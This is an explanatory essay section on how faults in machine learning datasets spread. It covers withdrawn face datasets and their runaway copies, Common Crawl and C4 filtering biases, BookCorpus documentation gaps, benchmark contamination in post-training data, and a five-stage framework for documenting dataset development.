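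Derived datasets kept the terms more often. Four of the seven that Peng and colleagues checked for MS-Celeb-1M had a non-commercial clause, as did all four derived from DukeMTMC. DukeMTMC's Creative Commons licence let people share altered versions if they kept the same terms. These numbers are tiny, but they suggest that terms may be passed on more often when a licence permits sharing under conditions than when it bans sharing.

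The withdrawals also made the licence terms harder to find. The official copies of both licences disappeared with the websites, and Peng and colleagues could find Microsoft's only in a web archive. Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site for research data, lists a copy of DukeMTMC-ReID as *Duke MTMC Dataset*, with the terms and licence fields blank. Someone who finds the data there would not learn that the original licence banned commercial use or that Duke had withdrawn the dataset.

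It is less clear whether a licence on photographs applies to a model trained on them. Peng and colleagues read 14 online discussions of this, most of them about ImageNet, which is also restricted to non-commercial use. One person wrote that nearly everyone assumes such licences don't apply to models, because it would be "extremely inconvenient if they did". A representative of PyTorch, a programming library that includes models trained on ImageNet, passed on legal advice that commercial use might be acceptable, but would not give a definite answer.

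Peng and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal and take no position on the law. Fourteen discussions can't establish how many companies sell products built on such models, but they show that developers were unsure of the rules and that the people who distributed the models could not clarify them. Microsoft had not made the rules clear either. Harvey points out that companies took part in its 2017 contest using MS-Celeb-1M, and that one of them, OrionStar, won and advertised the result.

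### Runaway data after the withdrawals

Harvey and LaPlace use the phrase "runaway data" for copies that a dataset's makers no longer control. MS-Celeb-1M reappeared on Academic Torrents in June 2019, and according to *Microsoft Celeb*, people had downloaded it 44 times by 10 June. The organisers of a contest at a leading computer vision conference that October offered a 25-gigabyte download of cropped faces from the dataset, and Huawei put up a $5,000 prize. In November, Microsoft researchers published a paper that used MS-Celeb-1M and released a smaller version on GitHub.

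Peng and colleagues measured continued use by sampling about a fifth of the papers. In the sampled papers from 2020, they counted 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and its derivatives and 73 of DukeMTMC and its derivatives, so the full set would contain several hundred uses.

| How the 2020 papers used the data | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 11 | 1 |
| Derived datasets | 17 | 72 |
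| Pre-trained models | 26 | 0 |

Removing the original datasets would have prevented very few of these uses. DukeMTMC-ReID, a derived dataset that could still be downloaded, accounted for 63 of the 73 uses of Duke data. Nearly half of the uses of MS-Celeb-1M were through models trained on it, and 20 of the 21 repositories still offered such a model.

Not all of these researchers ignored a withdrawal. A paper published in 2020 may report experiments from before April 2019, or the researchers may never have heard that the dataset had been withdrawn. Peng and colleagues had no comparison with similar datasets that stayed online, so they couldn't estimate how much use the withdrawals prevented. The original DukeMTMC may well have gone out of circulation, since Peng and colleagues found no remaining copy, but researchers had rarely used that version.

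Peng and colleagues found five Reddit posts from people asking where to get copies of the two datasets, and two of the posts mentioned or linked to reports about privacy. A student writing a thesis on person re-identification explained that all the papers on the subject used DukeMTMC. One practical difficulty with withdrawing a benchmark is that people who stop using it can no longer compare their results with earlier work.

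The makers' silence probably made things worse. Tomasi apologized in a student newspaper but not on the dataset's website, and Microsoft never gave an ethical reason for withdrawing its dataset. The Tiny Images team was clearer in 2020, when it asked people to delete their copies.

Nobody seems to have repeated the count for these face datasets since 2021. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) looked for systems that still used withdrawn datasets, including these two. A search of GitHub by dataset name found none, but a wider web search found some repositories. The paper cites 21 projects for MS-Celeb-1M, the same number that Peng and colleagues had found, so this is probably not a new count.

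Peng and colleagues had compared withdrawn datasets to retracted research papers. A newer paper, *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026), took a random sample of 400 papers retracted at least two years earlier. Of these, 212 (53%) had at least one citation from a work published a year or more after the retraction. OpenAlex, the index used for the count, marked nearly all of them as retracted, so a visible warning evidently doesn't stop every citation.

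The comparison is loose. The median retracted paper had only one such citation, and an attempt to determine how the later works used the papers failed. A scientist may cite a retracted paper to criticise it, whereas someone who trains a model on a withdrawn dataset reuses its pictures.

### From research benchmark to sales claim

Labeled Faces in the Wild was never withdrawn. The main change in its use was that companies began to quote their scores on it as evidence that their products worked, which did not depend on copies or derivatives of the dataset.

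Peng and colleagues traced this through archived versions of the dataset's website, which lists submitted results. Only 3 of the 38 results added before 2014 came from commercial systems, compared with 41 of the 49 added after 2016. Academic entries fell from 35 to 8, so part of the rise in the commercial share came from researchers losing interest.

They had good reason to, since there was little left to improve. In 2010 the best accuracy on the easiest version of the task, in which models could train on any outside data, was 84.5%. By 2021 it was 99.9%. Learned-Miller, Huang and RoyChowdhury, two of whom had helped make the dataset, wrote in a survey that performance on parts of the benchmark was approaching 100%.

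A score this close to perfect can help advertise a product, but it doesn't help buyers choose between products. The standard test has 6,000 pairs of photographs, and the dataset's website lists seven pairs with wrong labels. The makers left these uncorrected so that new results would be comparable with old ones. A system that judged every pair correctly would therefore score 99.88%. One company advertised that figure, and another advertised 99.87%.

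Verification is also easier than many of the jobs that such products do. If a system wrongly matches one in every 1,000 pairs of different people, comparing a passer-by with a police list of 10,000 suspects will produce about ten false matches on average. The same error rate might be acceptable for unlocking a phone, which requires only one comparison.

In 2019, twelve years after release, the makers added a disclaimer to the website, warning that nobody should conclude from the dataset that an algorithm is suitable for commercial use. The dataset contains no babies, very few children or people over 80, and relatively few women, and some ethnic groups are hardly represented or absent. Peng and colleagues observe that the makers had originally presented the dataset as diverse, which was fair when the alternative was pictures taken in a laboratory.

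The disclaimer has no legal force, because the makers released the dataset without a licence. Peng and colleagues found four companies that still advertised their scores on the dataset. They could not tell whether the makers had meant to discourage this, and the advertisements do not show that any customer relied on the scores. A stricter licence on the photographs might not have done much to prevent such advertising, since anyone can quote a score.

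### Datasets that are hard to identify

To follow the three datasets, Peng and colleagues also had to work out whether each paper had used one of the originals or one of the 35 datasets derived from them. Five of these 38 datasets had no name. None had a DOI, the permanent identifier that journals give to articles, and none was in a shared repository. The researchers could not locate three of the datasets and found two more only in a web archive.

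Peng and colleagues checked whether 60 papers that used the datasets included a web address or other directions to the data, and only six did. In 42 of 446 cases they could not determine which dataset the researchers had used, and in about 50 more it took considerable effort to find out. Seven papers, for instance, used a "cleaned" version of MS-Celeb-1M without specifying which one. Another named DukeMTMC, but its count of 702 people for training matched DukeMTMC-ReID.

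This makes it difficult to repeat an experiment and even harder to warn people about a fault. Of the 142 papers that used DukeMTMC-ReID, 63 cited only the paper that introduced it, 29 cited only the original DukeMTMC paper, and 50 cited both. If Duke had tried to contact everyone who cited its original paper, it would have missed the researchers behind 63 of the 142 papers, or 44%. Peng and colleagues want dataset makers to use shared repositories partly because these provide permanent identifiers, but the identifiers would help only if derived datasets also recorded what they came from.

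Dataset makers can't reliably track derivatives by keeping a list. The websites for Labeled Faces in the Wild and DukeMTMC both had one, but neither was close to complete. Peng and colleagues also struggled to find every derivative. Their earlier blog post, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, reported at least 14 datasets derived from Labeled Faces in the Wild. By the time they published the full study, they had found 20, and they knew of no systematic way to find the rest.

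## Inherited faults in the training data of generative models

Researchers could answer many questions about a face dataset by counting the people in it, but the datasets used to train generative models, which produce text or images, are too large to check this way. C4, a widely used collection of web text, has about 156 billion tokens (words and punctuation marks). A person reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need roughly a thousand years to finish it.

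The makers of such a collection know the rules they used to select text but not what the text contains, which makes it hard for them to keep the full records that Hutchinson and colleagues argue for. They could still record those rules, and other people can measure what the selected text contains.

A language model usually learns in two stages, and faults in the training data spread differently in each. Pre-training uses an enormous body of general text, most of it from the web. Post-training uses much smaller datasets, often of questions and answers, to teach the model to follow instructions.

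### How Common Crawl chooses pages

Common Crawl is a small California nonprofit that has copied web pages since 2008 and gives the copies away. Gil Elbaz founded it after leaving Google, which he feared could become a "monopoly of innovation" because it had so much data. For *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, Baack (2024) interviewed Common Crawl's director and main engineer and read its mailing list. He reports that Common Crawl supplied more than 80% of the tokens OpenAI collected for GPT-3, the model behind the first ChatGPT. The 60% given in other accounts is its share of the training mix, in which OpenAI gave smaller sources extra weight. Image collections such as LAION-5B also start from Common Crawl.

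People sometimes call Common Crawl a copy of the internet, but its staff reject the description. In 2023 each monthly crawl stopped at about three billion pages, from a list of 25 billion addresses, and about half of the pages had been in earlier crawls. Since 2017 Common Crawl has ranked websites by a measure called harmonic centrality:

centrality(x) = Σ 1 / d(y, x)

The sum runs over all other websites y, and d(y, x) is the smallest number of links that lead from y to x. If ten sites link to x directly and forty more reach it in two steps, x scores 10 + 40/2 = 30. The crawler is more likely to visit sites with high scores, and it copies more pages from them.

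This ranking helps avoid spam, but it also favours sites that are already well connected. Baack expects it to miss pages from communities with little presence online. Most of the text is in English, partly because the crawler runs from the United States and multilingual sites tend to send it their English version. ImageNet's makers had a similar problem when they relied on search engines for photographs.

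Common Crawl fits the description of infrastructure better than most datasets. BigScience, a research project that built an open multilingual model in 2021 and 2022, included Common Crawl data partly because leaving it out would "risk invalidating comparisons" with earlier models. Yet when GPT-3 came out in 2020, Common Crawl had one employee, and its founder, Gil Elbaz, paid for everything.

Common Crawl had much of what Hutchinson and colleagues ask for, including a known owner, public code and regular updates, but it passes on hate speech and pornography because its staff choose not to remove them. The director told Baack that someone studying hate speech would want those pages, and that filtering is a job for whoever uses the data. A clear owner therefore doesn't help much if the owner thinks someone else should fix the fault.

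### From Common Crawl to C4

*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) describes how Google researchers made C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, from the April 2019 crawl to train a language model called T5. The main filters for C4 are simple rules.

| Rule | What it removes |
|---|---|
| Keep a page only if software is at least 99% sure it is in English | Other languages, and probably many pages that mix languages |
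| Keep a line only if it has three or more words and ends with a punctuation mark such as a full stop | Menus, buttons and headings, and probably many lists, tables and poems |
| Keep a page only if it has at least five sentences | Very short pages |
| Drop any page containing "lorem ipsum" | Unfinished pages with placeholder text |
| Keep one copy of any repeated three-sentence passage | Duplicated text |
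| Drop any page containing a word on a list of "bad" words | Pornography and insults, along with much else |

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) audited the result in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*. Before filtering, there were 1.1 billion English pages containing 1.4 trillion tokens. The rules other than the word list reduced these to 395 million pages and 198 billion tokens, and the word list then reduced them to 365 million pages and 156 billion tokens.

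By these figures, the word list removed 8% of the remaining pages but 21% of the remaining text. The pages it removed were on average about three times as long as those it kept, probably because a longer page is more likely to contain a listed word.

### What the audit of C4 found

The word list was originally made to stop a search engine from suggesting rude words as people typed, where blocking a harmless suggestion does little harm. Dodge and colleagues used software to sort 100,000 of the pages that were removed from C4 because of the list into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Some of the others were about medicine, law or politics.

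The list was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation. Dodge and colleagues read a sample of removed pages. Most were the kind of material the list was meant to catch, but they judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive.

They also used a statistical model to estimate each page's dialect. The list removed 42% of the pages classed as African American English and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those classed as white-aligned English. The model was trained on tweets, so its estimates for web pages are uncertain.

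The word list explains little of the shortage of African American English in C4. Pages classed as African American English make up 0.07% of C4, and would have made up only about 0.11% without the list. Most of the shortage must come from elsewhere, such as the crawl, the other filters or the dialect model's failure to detect the dialect in ordinary web pages. Dodge and colleagues recommend dropping the word list, which would be sensible but would not fix the shortage.

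The largest single source of text in C4 is Google's patent website. More than a tenth of those patents came from patent offices that require a language other than English, so much of their English text is probably machine-translated. Some older patents also contain many scanning errors. A model trained on C4 in 2019 was therefore learning partly from machine-generated text, before chatbots became common.

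To see whether a fault reached a finished model, Dodge and colleagues tested UnifiedQA, a question-answering model that other researchers had built from T5. They gave it 294,000 questions that each named people from two ethnic groups and asked, for instance, which was the bad driver. The model tended to favour "Jewish" and to disfavour "Arab". In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". This is consistent with the model having picked up the bias from C4, but proving it would require retraining the model on altered text, which Dodge and colleagues did not do.

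*BloombergGPT* (2023), the paper on a language model for finance, cites the audit's finding about patents but still reports taking 19.48% of the training data from C4, which the model's developers considered high in quality. They also added a recent copy of Wikipedia because the copies in C4 and another collection were out of date. They could work around the faults they knew about, which modestly supports the case for documentation.

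Nobody in this chain has much reason to repair C4 itself. Baack observes that the makers of the popular filtered versions of Common Crawl built them to train their own models and did not revise the filters after criticism. He suggests funding independent organisations to keep filtering Common Crawl and respond to complaints.

### BookCorpus and documentation debt

BookCorpus was documented much less thoroughly than C4, whose makers published their filtering scripts. Researchers in Toronto and at MIT introduced BookCorpus in a 2015 paper on matching books to their film versions. The paper described the dataset in one paragraph and gave six summary statistics. BookCorpus later became part of the training data for more than thirty language models, including Google's BERT and early versions of OpenAI's GPT.

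Bandy and Vincent (2021) tried to write the missing documents six years later by answering the questions in a datasheet, a standard form about a dataset's purpose, contents and collection. The "documentation debt" in their paper's title, *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, is the work that dataset makers leave undone at release and others have to do later, usually with less information.

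BookCorpus was supposed to contain 11,038 books, but only 7,185 were unique, and some appeared five times. Another 98 files were empty. Romance made up 26% of the collection, compared with 16% of the books listed on Smashwords, the self-publishing site that was the source of the collection. Bandy and Vincent found the duplicates by comparing file names and then running a standard program on the matching files, which the dataset's original makers could have done just as easily.

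The duplicates may not have mattered for matching books to films. They matter more for language models, whose developers try to remove repeated text.

Many of the books also carried notices that prohibited copying or distributing them, both of which the dataset's makers had done. One notice, which appears 109 times, prohibits this even though the book is free. Of the 2,680 books that Bandy and Vincent could match to current listings, 406 were no longer free. A Smashwords author told The Guardian in 2016 that "it didn't even occur to me that a machine could read my book".

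Bandy and Vincent could not establish which of the original researchers had collected the books, exactly when, or how they had cleaned the text. The official website no longer offered the dataset, and they obtained a copy only through a security flaw. They believe it is close to the original but can't be sure that it is the version used to train BERT. They estimated that the books came from about 3,490 writers, but their calculation swaps two digits in the number of books, and the corrected estimate is about 3,210.

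### Publishers and permission

News publishers now make the same complaint about Common Crawl. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the trade body Digital Content Next sent Common Crawl a legal letter demanding that it stop copying protected articles from the body's members and delete those it already had. Common Crawl publishes a list of website owners who have opted out, and one entry covers more than 900 news sites. The publishers reply that copyright law does not require them to opt out.

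Publishers dispute what Common Crawl has copied and deleted. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* summarises a November 2025 investigation by The Atlantic, which found millions of paywalled articles in the archive. Common Crawl denies going "behind paywalls" and says it obeys robots.txt, a file that sets out what crawlers may copy from a website.

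The Atlantic also reported that articles from The New York Times and Danish publishers were still available after Common Crawl had agreed to remove them. Common Crawl's executive director, Rich Skrenta, answered that nobody had promised instant or complete removal. In a statement quoted in PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims*, the organisation said it had made the requested changes "to the extent technically possible".

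Even complete removal would not delete existing copies of the text, such as those in C4. The withdrawn face datasets had the same problem. A robots.txt file can only stop future crawls.

Blocking crawlers can also damage the historical record. Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026) reports that large publishers had begun to block the Internet Archive, a public library of old web pages, earlier in the year because they feared AI companies would take training data from it. Researchers who study datasets rely on such archives. Dodge and colleagues used the Internet Archive to estimate the age of pages in C4, and a web archive preserved Microsoft's licence for MS-Celeb-1M. As more publishers withdraw, new crawls will also contain less professional journalism, so applying C4's rules to a 2026 crawl would produce a different mixture of text.

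Users can't always rely on a dataset's licence to learn what they may do with the data. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* began with 40 well-known image datasets and could not identify a licence for many of them. Others had only an informal note that asked for a citation or ruled out commercial use. The proportions may not hold for text datasets, but BookCorpus's makers also never stated any terms, although many of the books in it carried their own.

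### The family tree of post-training data

Post-training datasets are small enough for people to inspect, and many are public on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Their makers usually build on existing data by rewriting older questions, asking a stronger model for better answers, or merging several datasets.

In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to trace which datasets were derived from which, starting with 83 popular ones. For each dataset, an agent read the description and looked for linked papers, code and blog posts. Other agents recorded the names of the parent datasets, how the makers had changed them, the supporting passage and a confidence rating. Another agent merged different names for the same dataset, and people reviewed the uncertain cases. The agents then repeated the search on every parent until they reached datasets with no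 known parent or a release date before 2020. This produced a graph of 430 datasets and 971 links.

An earlier project from the same Shanghai laboratory, *OpenDataArena* (2025), started with 70 datasets and ended with 411 datasets and 941 links. The two projects used nearly the same method, so their close agreement is not independent confirmation. Li and colleagues also don't report how often the agents were right. If a description said only that a dataset was "based on" another, the agents had to guess how the two were related or record it as a direct copy.

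The number of links means less than it seems to. Four large collections of general text account for 314 of the 971 links. One of them, FineWeb, is built from Common Crawl, and many of its 111 listed parents are probably just separate crawls.

Developers repeatedly build new datasets from the same few sources. MATH, a set of competition problems, is a direct source for 19 other datasets, and GSM8K, a set of school word problems, is a direct source for 14. A wrong answer in either could spread widely, although developers who generate new answers might correct it.

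Li and colleagues measured duplication by counting examples with exactly the same instruction, input and answer. In 17 of the 83 datasets, more than 1% of the examples were redundant. The highest share was 46.48%, in open-instruct-v1. That dataset included self_instruct twice, once directly and once through Alpaca, a dataset derived from it. This test misses rewritten copies, so the true overlap is probably higher.

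As an alternative, Li and colleagues selected 570,000 questions from 31 datasets with no listed parents. They compared the variety of the resulting dataset with that of others using the Vendi score, which estimates how many effectively different questions a dataset contains. The score is 1 if all the questions are the same and equals the number of questions if none resemble each other. The new dataset scored 452, compared with 133 for OpenThoughts3, which is twice as large. Li and colleagues did not train a model on the new dataset, so it is unclear whether the extra variety is useful.

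### Benchmark questions passed down the chain

Test questions can spread in the same way, which is called benchmark contamination. It can make a score meaningless if the model has memorized the answers. Li and colleagues traced questions from TheoremQA, a benchmark of problems that require mathematical or scientific theorems, through three generations of training data.

| Training dataset, from parent to descendant | TheoremQA questions found in it |
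|---|---|
| Open-Platypus | 564 of 799 (71%) |
| OpenHermes-2.5 | 498 of 799 (62%) |
| AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled | 371 of 799 (46%) |

A developer who checked only the direct parents of the third dataset could easily miss this. Similarly, Caco-1.3M contains 38% of the questions in Omni-MATH, a benchmark of olympiad problems. Caco-1.3M's creators did not add the benchmark themselves, but two of the datasets they used contained it.

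Pre-training data also contain test material, usually because it was already on the web. Dodge and colleagues searched C4 for exact matches with common language benchmarks. They found 25% of the reference answers for one summarization benchmark, and 54% of the input sentences for another benchmark, whose makers had taken them from Wikipedia. A match with only the input is less serious, because the web page doesn't include the answer to the test.

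Li and colleagues did not measure how much leaked questions raise scores, but we can estimate a rough limit for one dataset. OpenDataArena ranks datasets by training the same models on each and testing them on 22 benchmarks. AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled came first in mathematics, where it raised one model's average by 37.7 points. The dataset contains 29% of the questions in Omni-MATH, one of the ranking's nine mathematics benchmarks. Even if the model answered all of those questions from memory and would otherwise have got every one wrong, its average would rise by only about 3 points, assuming the nine benchmarks count equally, so these leaks can't explain most of the gain.

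Leaked test problems could have a much larger effect on the coding scores. The same dataset contains 45 of the 101 LiveCodeBench problems that Li and colleagues checked, and LiveCodeBench is one of four coding benchmarks in the ranking. If the ranking used the same problems, the leak could account for up to 11 points of the dataset's 18.5-point gain. The real effect is probably smaller, because the model could have solved some of the problems anyway, but even a few points could easily change which dataset ranks first.

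### Whether filtering and generated data break the chain

These faults may fade to some extent as developers filter their data and increasingly use models to write new examples. DeepMath-103K descends from OpenHermes-2.5, yet Li and colleagues list no TheoremQA questions in it, perhaps because its developers removed them. OmniThought-0528, a descendant of DeepMath-103K, contains only 35 of the 799 questions.

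Filtering works best when developers know exactly what they are looking for, such as a published list of test questions. It is less reliable for vaguer aims like "quality", and it can introduce faults of its own. To make Pile-CC, another popular version of Common Crawl, the group EleutherAI trained a classifier to keep pages similar to those that people had shared on Reddit and that had received at least three upvotes. Models trained on Pile-CC therefore inherit, to some extent, a bias toward the kinds of pages Reddit users liked in 2020.

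Generated data often keep part of the data they were made from. In distillation, a common method, developers keep the original question and have a stronger model write a new answer. This can replace a wrong answer, but a leaked test question remains in the dataset and may now come with a better solution for the next model to memorise.

If developers have a model write the questions too, the new dataset depends on that model instead of an older dataset. The graph that Li and colleagues built omits this dependence because it links only datasets. The 31 sources it treats as original include one made with Magpie, a method that gets a model to produce questions without giving it any examples. If that model had memorised test questions or learned a stereotype, these could reappear in its output with no recorded source.

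Neither lineage project tested how often that happens. They show that copied questions can survive several rounds of processing, but not whether subtler faults, such as the gaps in dialect coverage that Dodge and colleagues found, do too.

### Undisclosed training data

All of these studies depended on public data. Baack reports that OpenAI disclosed nothing about GPT-4's pre-training data, and Meta disclosed nothing about Llama 2's, for "competitive reasons". He adds that OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent company have their own crawlers. Findings about C4, which dates from 2019, may therefore have little relevance to the models that most people use.

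Outsiders can test such a model for bias or try to make it repeat passages it has memorised, but if it handles a dialect badly, they can't tell whether the crawler missed the relevant pages, a filter removed them or later training caused the problem. They also can't calculate what share of a benchmark was in the training data. Li and colleagues face the same limit with public datasets, since their agents can't find a parent dataset that the makers never documented.

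Some information may not exist even inside the company. Joe Mullin, in a June 2026 post on Techdirt's *ai training* page, objects to a California disclosure bill, arguing that the US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of copyrighted works to check against. That is a fair objection to demanding a complete list of protected works, but not to demanding the names of the datasets a developer used, the dates of its crawls or the rules of its filters, which the developer needed to know to build the model.

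## Documenting every stage of a dataset's development

Six years after BookCorpus was released, Bandy and Vincent had to reconstruct how it was made, and they could not recover some of the information. Hutchinson and colleagues want dataset makers to record each decision, and the reason for it, as they make it. They divide the work into five stages taken from software development, each with its own document and owner, so their proposal depends partly on whether making a dataset is like writing software.

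### Why treat dataset work as engineering

Their main argument is that a dataset should be judged by how well it serves its purpose, because people make datasets to train or test models. That makes it a work of engineering, which tries to achieve something, rather than science, which tries to find out what is true. This argument fits ImageNet better than the Pima data, which medical researchers collected to learn about diabetes. But anyone who reuses scientific data to build a product still has to check whether the data suit the product.

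Hutchinson and colleagues also compare a dataset to the simplified models engineers use before building the real thing. Both keep some features of reality and drop others. For a dataset, the choice is partly political, because somebody decides which people to include and what to record about them. Hutchinson and colleagues take the engineer Irfan Alvi's advice to treat a dataset as "guilty until proven innocent". Dataset makers should write down their assumptions, ask independent people to check the work, and test how much the results depend on particular choices.

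Engineering problems also tend to change while people work on them. A team may discover during labelling that its categories overlap, or a year later that the streets it photographed have changed. Hutchinson and colleagues therefore draw the five stages as a cycle, in which the team can revisit its original goals after a failed test.

Their last argument borrows a description of four cultures of programming, all of which they find in machine learning: mathematicians who value proof, hackers who move fast and fix things later, managers who divide up responsibility and keep records, and engineers who measure errors and plan for them. They mainly want to strengthen the managerial culture, which is probably why the proposal calls for so much documentation.

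The comparison with software is weakest where there is no agreed right answer. A programmer can check whether a function has sorted a list correctly, but whether a person half hidden behind a van counts as a pedestrian depends on a definition that someone has to choose. This makes datasets harder to test than most programs, and it is also a good reason to write the definition down.

### The five documents

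| Document | Main question | People responsible or involved | Software counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements specification | Do we need data, and what must they be like? | Requirements owner, stakeholders, reviewer | Software requirements |
| Design document | How will we meet the requirements, and at what cost to other aims? | Design owner, subject expert, reviewer | Software design document |
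| Implementation diary | What did we do, and why did we do it that way? | Implementation owner, collectors and labellers | Comments in code |
| Testing report | Do the data meet the requirements, and are they safe to use? | Data scientist, adversarial tester | Acceptance and security tests |
| Maintenance plan | How will we find and fix errors and outdated data? | Maintainer, funder, people who report errors or contest the data | Software maintenance plan |

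Hutchinson and colleagues provide templates for the requirements, design and testing documents, but not for the diary or the maintenance plan. The requirements template includes a log of changes and a grid for signatures. *AI Competitions and Benchmarks*, which adapts the same cycle, lets a few people share the roles, so a small team doesn't need a different person for each one.

### A pedestrian dataset, from requirements to upkeep

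Suppose a bus company wants a camera system that warns drivers about people in the road. The requirements owner must first ask whether data are the best solution, since better mirrors or a lower speed limit might prevent more accidents. If the company still wants the system, the owner consults drivers, passengers, disability groups and residents along the routes. Drivers may want few false alarms, while wheelchair users may want the system to react to anything that might be a person. The specification records the disagreement and how the company settled it.

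The specification also defines a pedestrian, in this case anyone on foot or in a wheelchair, including road workers but not cyclists. It rules out uses such as tracking individuals. Then it lists requirements that the finished dataset can pass or fail, for example:

*In a random sample of 1,000 pedestrians photographed after dark, at least 980 must have a box drawn around them.*

Hutchinson and colleagues warn that teams tend to start collecting data before finishing this stage, or to write requirements that fit a dataset they already have. Both mistakes would be tempting here because the buses already carry security cameras.

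The design document explains how the company will meet the requirements. Its owner first looks for an existing dataset, because if one is good enough there is usually no reason to make another. Suppose the available street images come from cameras mounted at car height, and few were taken at night. The owner decides to put new cameras on 20 buses from October to March, blur faces automatically, and have two people label each image. The document also records why the company rejected cheaper footage from taxis.

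Once work on the dataset begins, the team keeps a diary. Computer logs already record most of what happened, so the useful entries explain why. For example, labellers might keep disagreeing about people who are visible only as dark outlines. The supervisor tells them to skip any outline they aren't sure about, and notes the instruction and the reason. Hutchinson and colleagues suggest that the labelling software could hold these notes, or that a team could use an issue tracker and block each decision until somebody has justified it.

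### Testing the pedestrian dataset

The simpler kind of test checks whether the dataset meets its requirements. Independent checkers look for every pedestrian in a random sample of images and count how many have boxes. They find that labellers marked 988 of 1,000 pedestrians in daytime images but only 959 of 1,000 in night images, so the dataset fails the test.

An overall average would have hidden this failure, because if one pedestrian in ten appears in a night image, the labellers still marked about 98.5% of all pedestrians. The November diary entry suggests the cause. The company can relabel the night images or restrict the system to daytime.

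Because the checkers look at a sample, a dataset in which exactly 98% of night pedestrians have boxes would still fail the requirement more than 40% of the time by chance. Bad luck is unlikely to explain a result of 959, but it could explain a result of 978. The specification should therefore state, before anyone knows the result, what happens after a narrow failure, such as checking a larger second sample.

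Some requirements concern things that aren't visible in the images. If the company promised to put notices on its buses about the cameras, the tester needs dated evidence that it did. The testing template also lists the requirements that nobody tested, with the reasons. A known gap in the tests is less dangerous than one nobody has noticed. Hutchinson and colleagues cite the Apollo missions, which flew with known programming errors whose effects the engineers had documented.

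Adversarial testing is a search for harms that the requirements missed. The tester tries to make the dataset fail, like an attacker in software security. For the bus images, the tester might paint over all the people and train a model on what is left. If the model can still predict where pedestrians were, it has probably learned to use zebra crossings as a cue, and a system trained on these images may miss people who cross elsewhere. The tester might also try to recognise regular visitors to a clinic from their coats and bags, despite the blurred faces.

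Neither fault would violate a requirement, because nobody thought to write one against it. The next round can add requirements that rule out both. An adversarial tester can still find only the problems they think to look for, so it helps to choose someone who did not design the dataset.

The maintenance plan covers three kinds of work. Corrective maintenance fixes errors, such as a missing box. Adaptive maintenance updates the data when the world changes, for instance when the city redesigns its crossings. Preventive maintenance addresses problems before they occur, such as a supplier ending support for the labelling software. If the company later wants to detect electric scooters as well, that new requirement starts the cycle again. The plan also includes instructions for residents who want to request the removal of a picture.

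### Information without consequences

Hutchinson and colleagues distinguish three phases of accountability: information, discussion and consequences. All three involve a forum, the people or body entitled to judge those responsible. In the bus example, the company might send its testing report to the city's transport authority. The authority might then ask why labellers skipped dark outlines, and ban the system at night until the company fixes the labels.

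The five documents only supply information. If the company can keep the report to itself, or the authority has no power over warning systems, the buses run even though the night failure is on record. Hutchinson and colleagues acknowledge this, calling better records necessary but not sufficient. They discuss audits as one way to use the records, but the internal audits they describe measure a project against the organisation's own policies, so a company with weak policies could pass.

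*AI Competitions and Benchmarks* recommends keeping a full private record for audits and a shorter public one for users. Withholding the names of people in a dataset is sensible, but this arrangement also lets a company decide which of its mistakes to keep confidential.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability for computer systems in 1996, and Hutchinson and colleagues apply three of them to datasets. One is the problem of many hands. A camera supplier, a contractor and dozens of labellers may all have contributed to a fault, and each can blame the others. Naming an owner for each stage helps, although some faults arise between stages. In the bus example, the supervisor gave the bad instruction, but the requirements owner had not said how to treat people who are barely visible.

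Another barrier is unintended artefacts, such as the link between pedestrians and zebra crossings. Nobody put them there on purpose, so nobody feels responsible for them. If the makers write down what they intended, it is easier to show that the data differ from it, and adversarial testing gives somebody the job of looking for artefacts. The third barrier is that people use the data as a scapegoat, which is harder to do when a record shows who chose the data and why.

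Nissenbaum's remaining barrier is legal liability, which Hutchinson and colleagues treat as outside their scope. The omission matters because people who fear being sued have a strong reason not to put their names on a document.

### Cost, unforeseen uses and found data

Writing five documents takes time, and often someone else benefits. Hutchinson and colleagues want employers to recognise work on requirements as part of someone's job, but they don't estimate the hours involved.

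Interviews with people who work on self-driving systems suggest that skipping this work can be expensive. For *RE for AI in Practice*, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people from six companies and four research organisations about the rules they give to labellers. One data scientist said that correcting errors caused by tight budgets cost three times as much as labelling properly at the start. If that figure is right and 10% of labels need correcting, the corrections add 30% to the labelling bill. A clear specification that prevented half of these errors would then pay for itself if it cost less than 15% of the original bill.

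That is one person's estimate, and the interviews can't show that better documents would have prevented the errors, but they do show that the problems in the bus example are realistic. Participants were unsure whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian. Some teams changed the rules during a project and sent finished batches back for correction. One participant couldn't trace a fault to the version of the labels that had caused it, and wanted to know which batch had followed which version of the rules. A dated diary would record this and take little effort to keep.

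Saeeda and colleagues also found that rules have limits. One participant pointed out that guidelines can't be both concise and cover every situation, and another said that each attempt to pin down the rare cases turns up more exceptions. Labellers may not read a long specification, so it is probably better to write a short one, try it on a few hundred images and revise it. *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* similarly advises teams to run quickly through the whole cycle once, because a small trial can reveal problems such as an online survey that lacks a consent question.

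Foreseeing later uses is harder. The requirements template has a section for unintended uses, but nobody who planned the diabetes study at Gila River could have listed software testing in it. Records can still help, because the makers only have to describe what they did, and a later user can check the dataset against new requirements. For example, a company that makes delivery robots could learn from the design document that the cameras for the bus images were more than two metres above the ground, and reject the images without training a model first.

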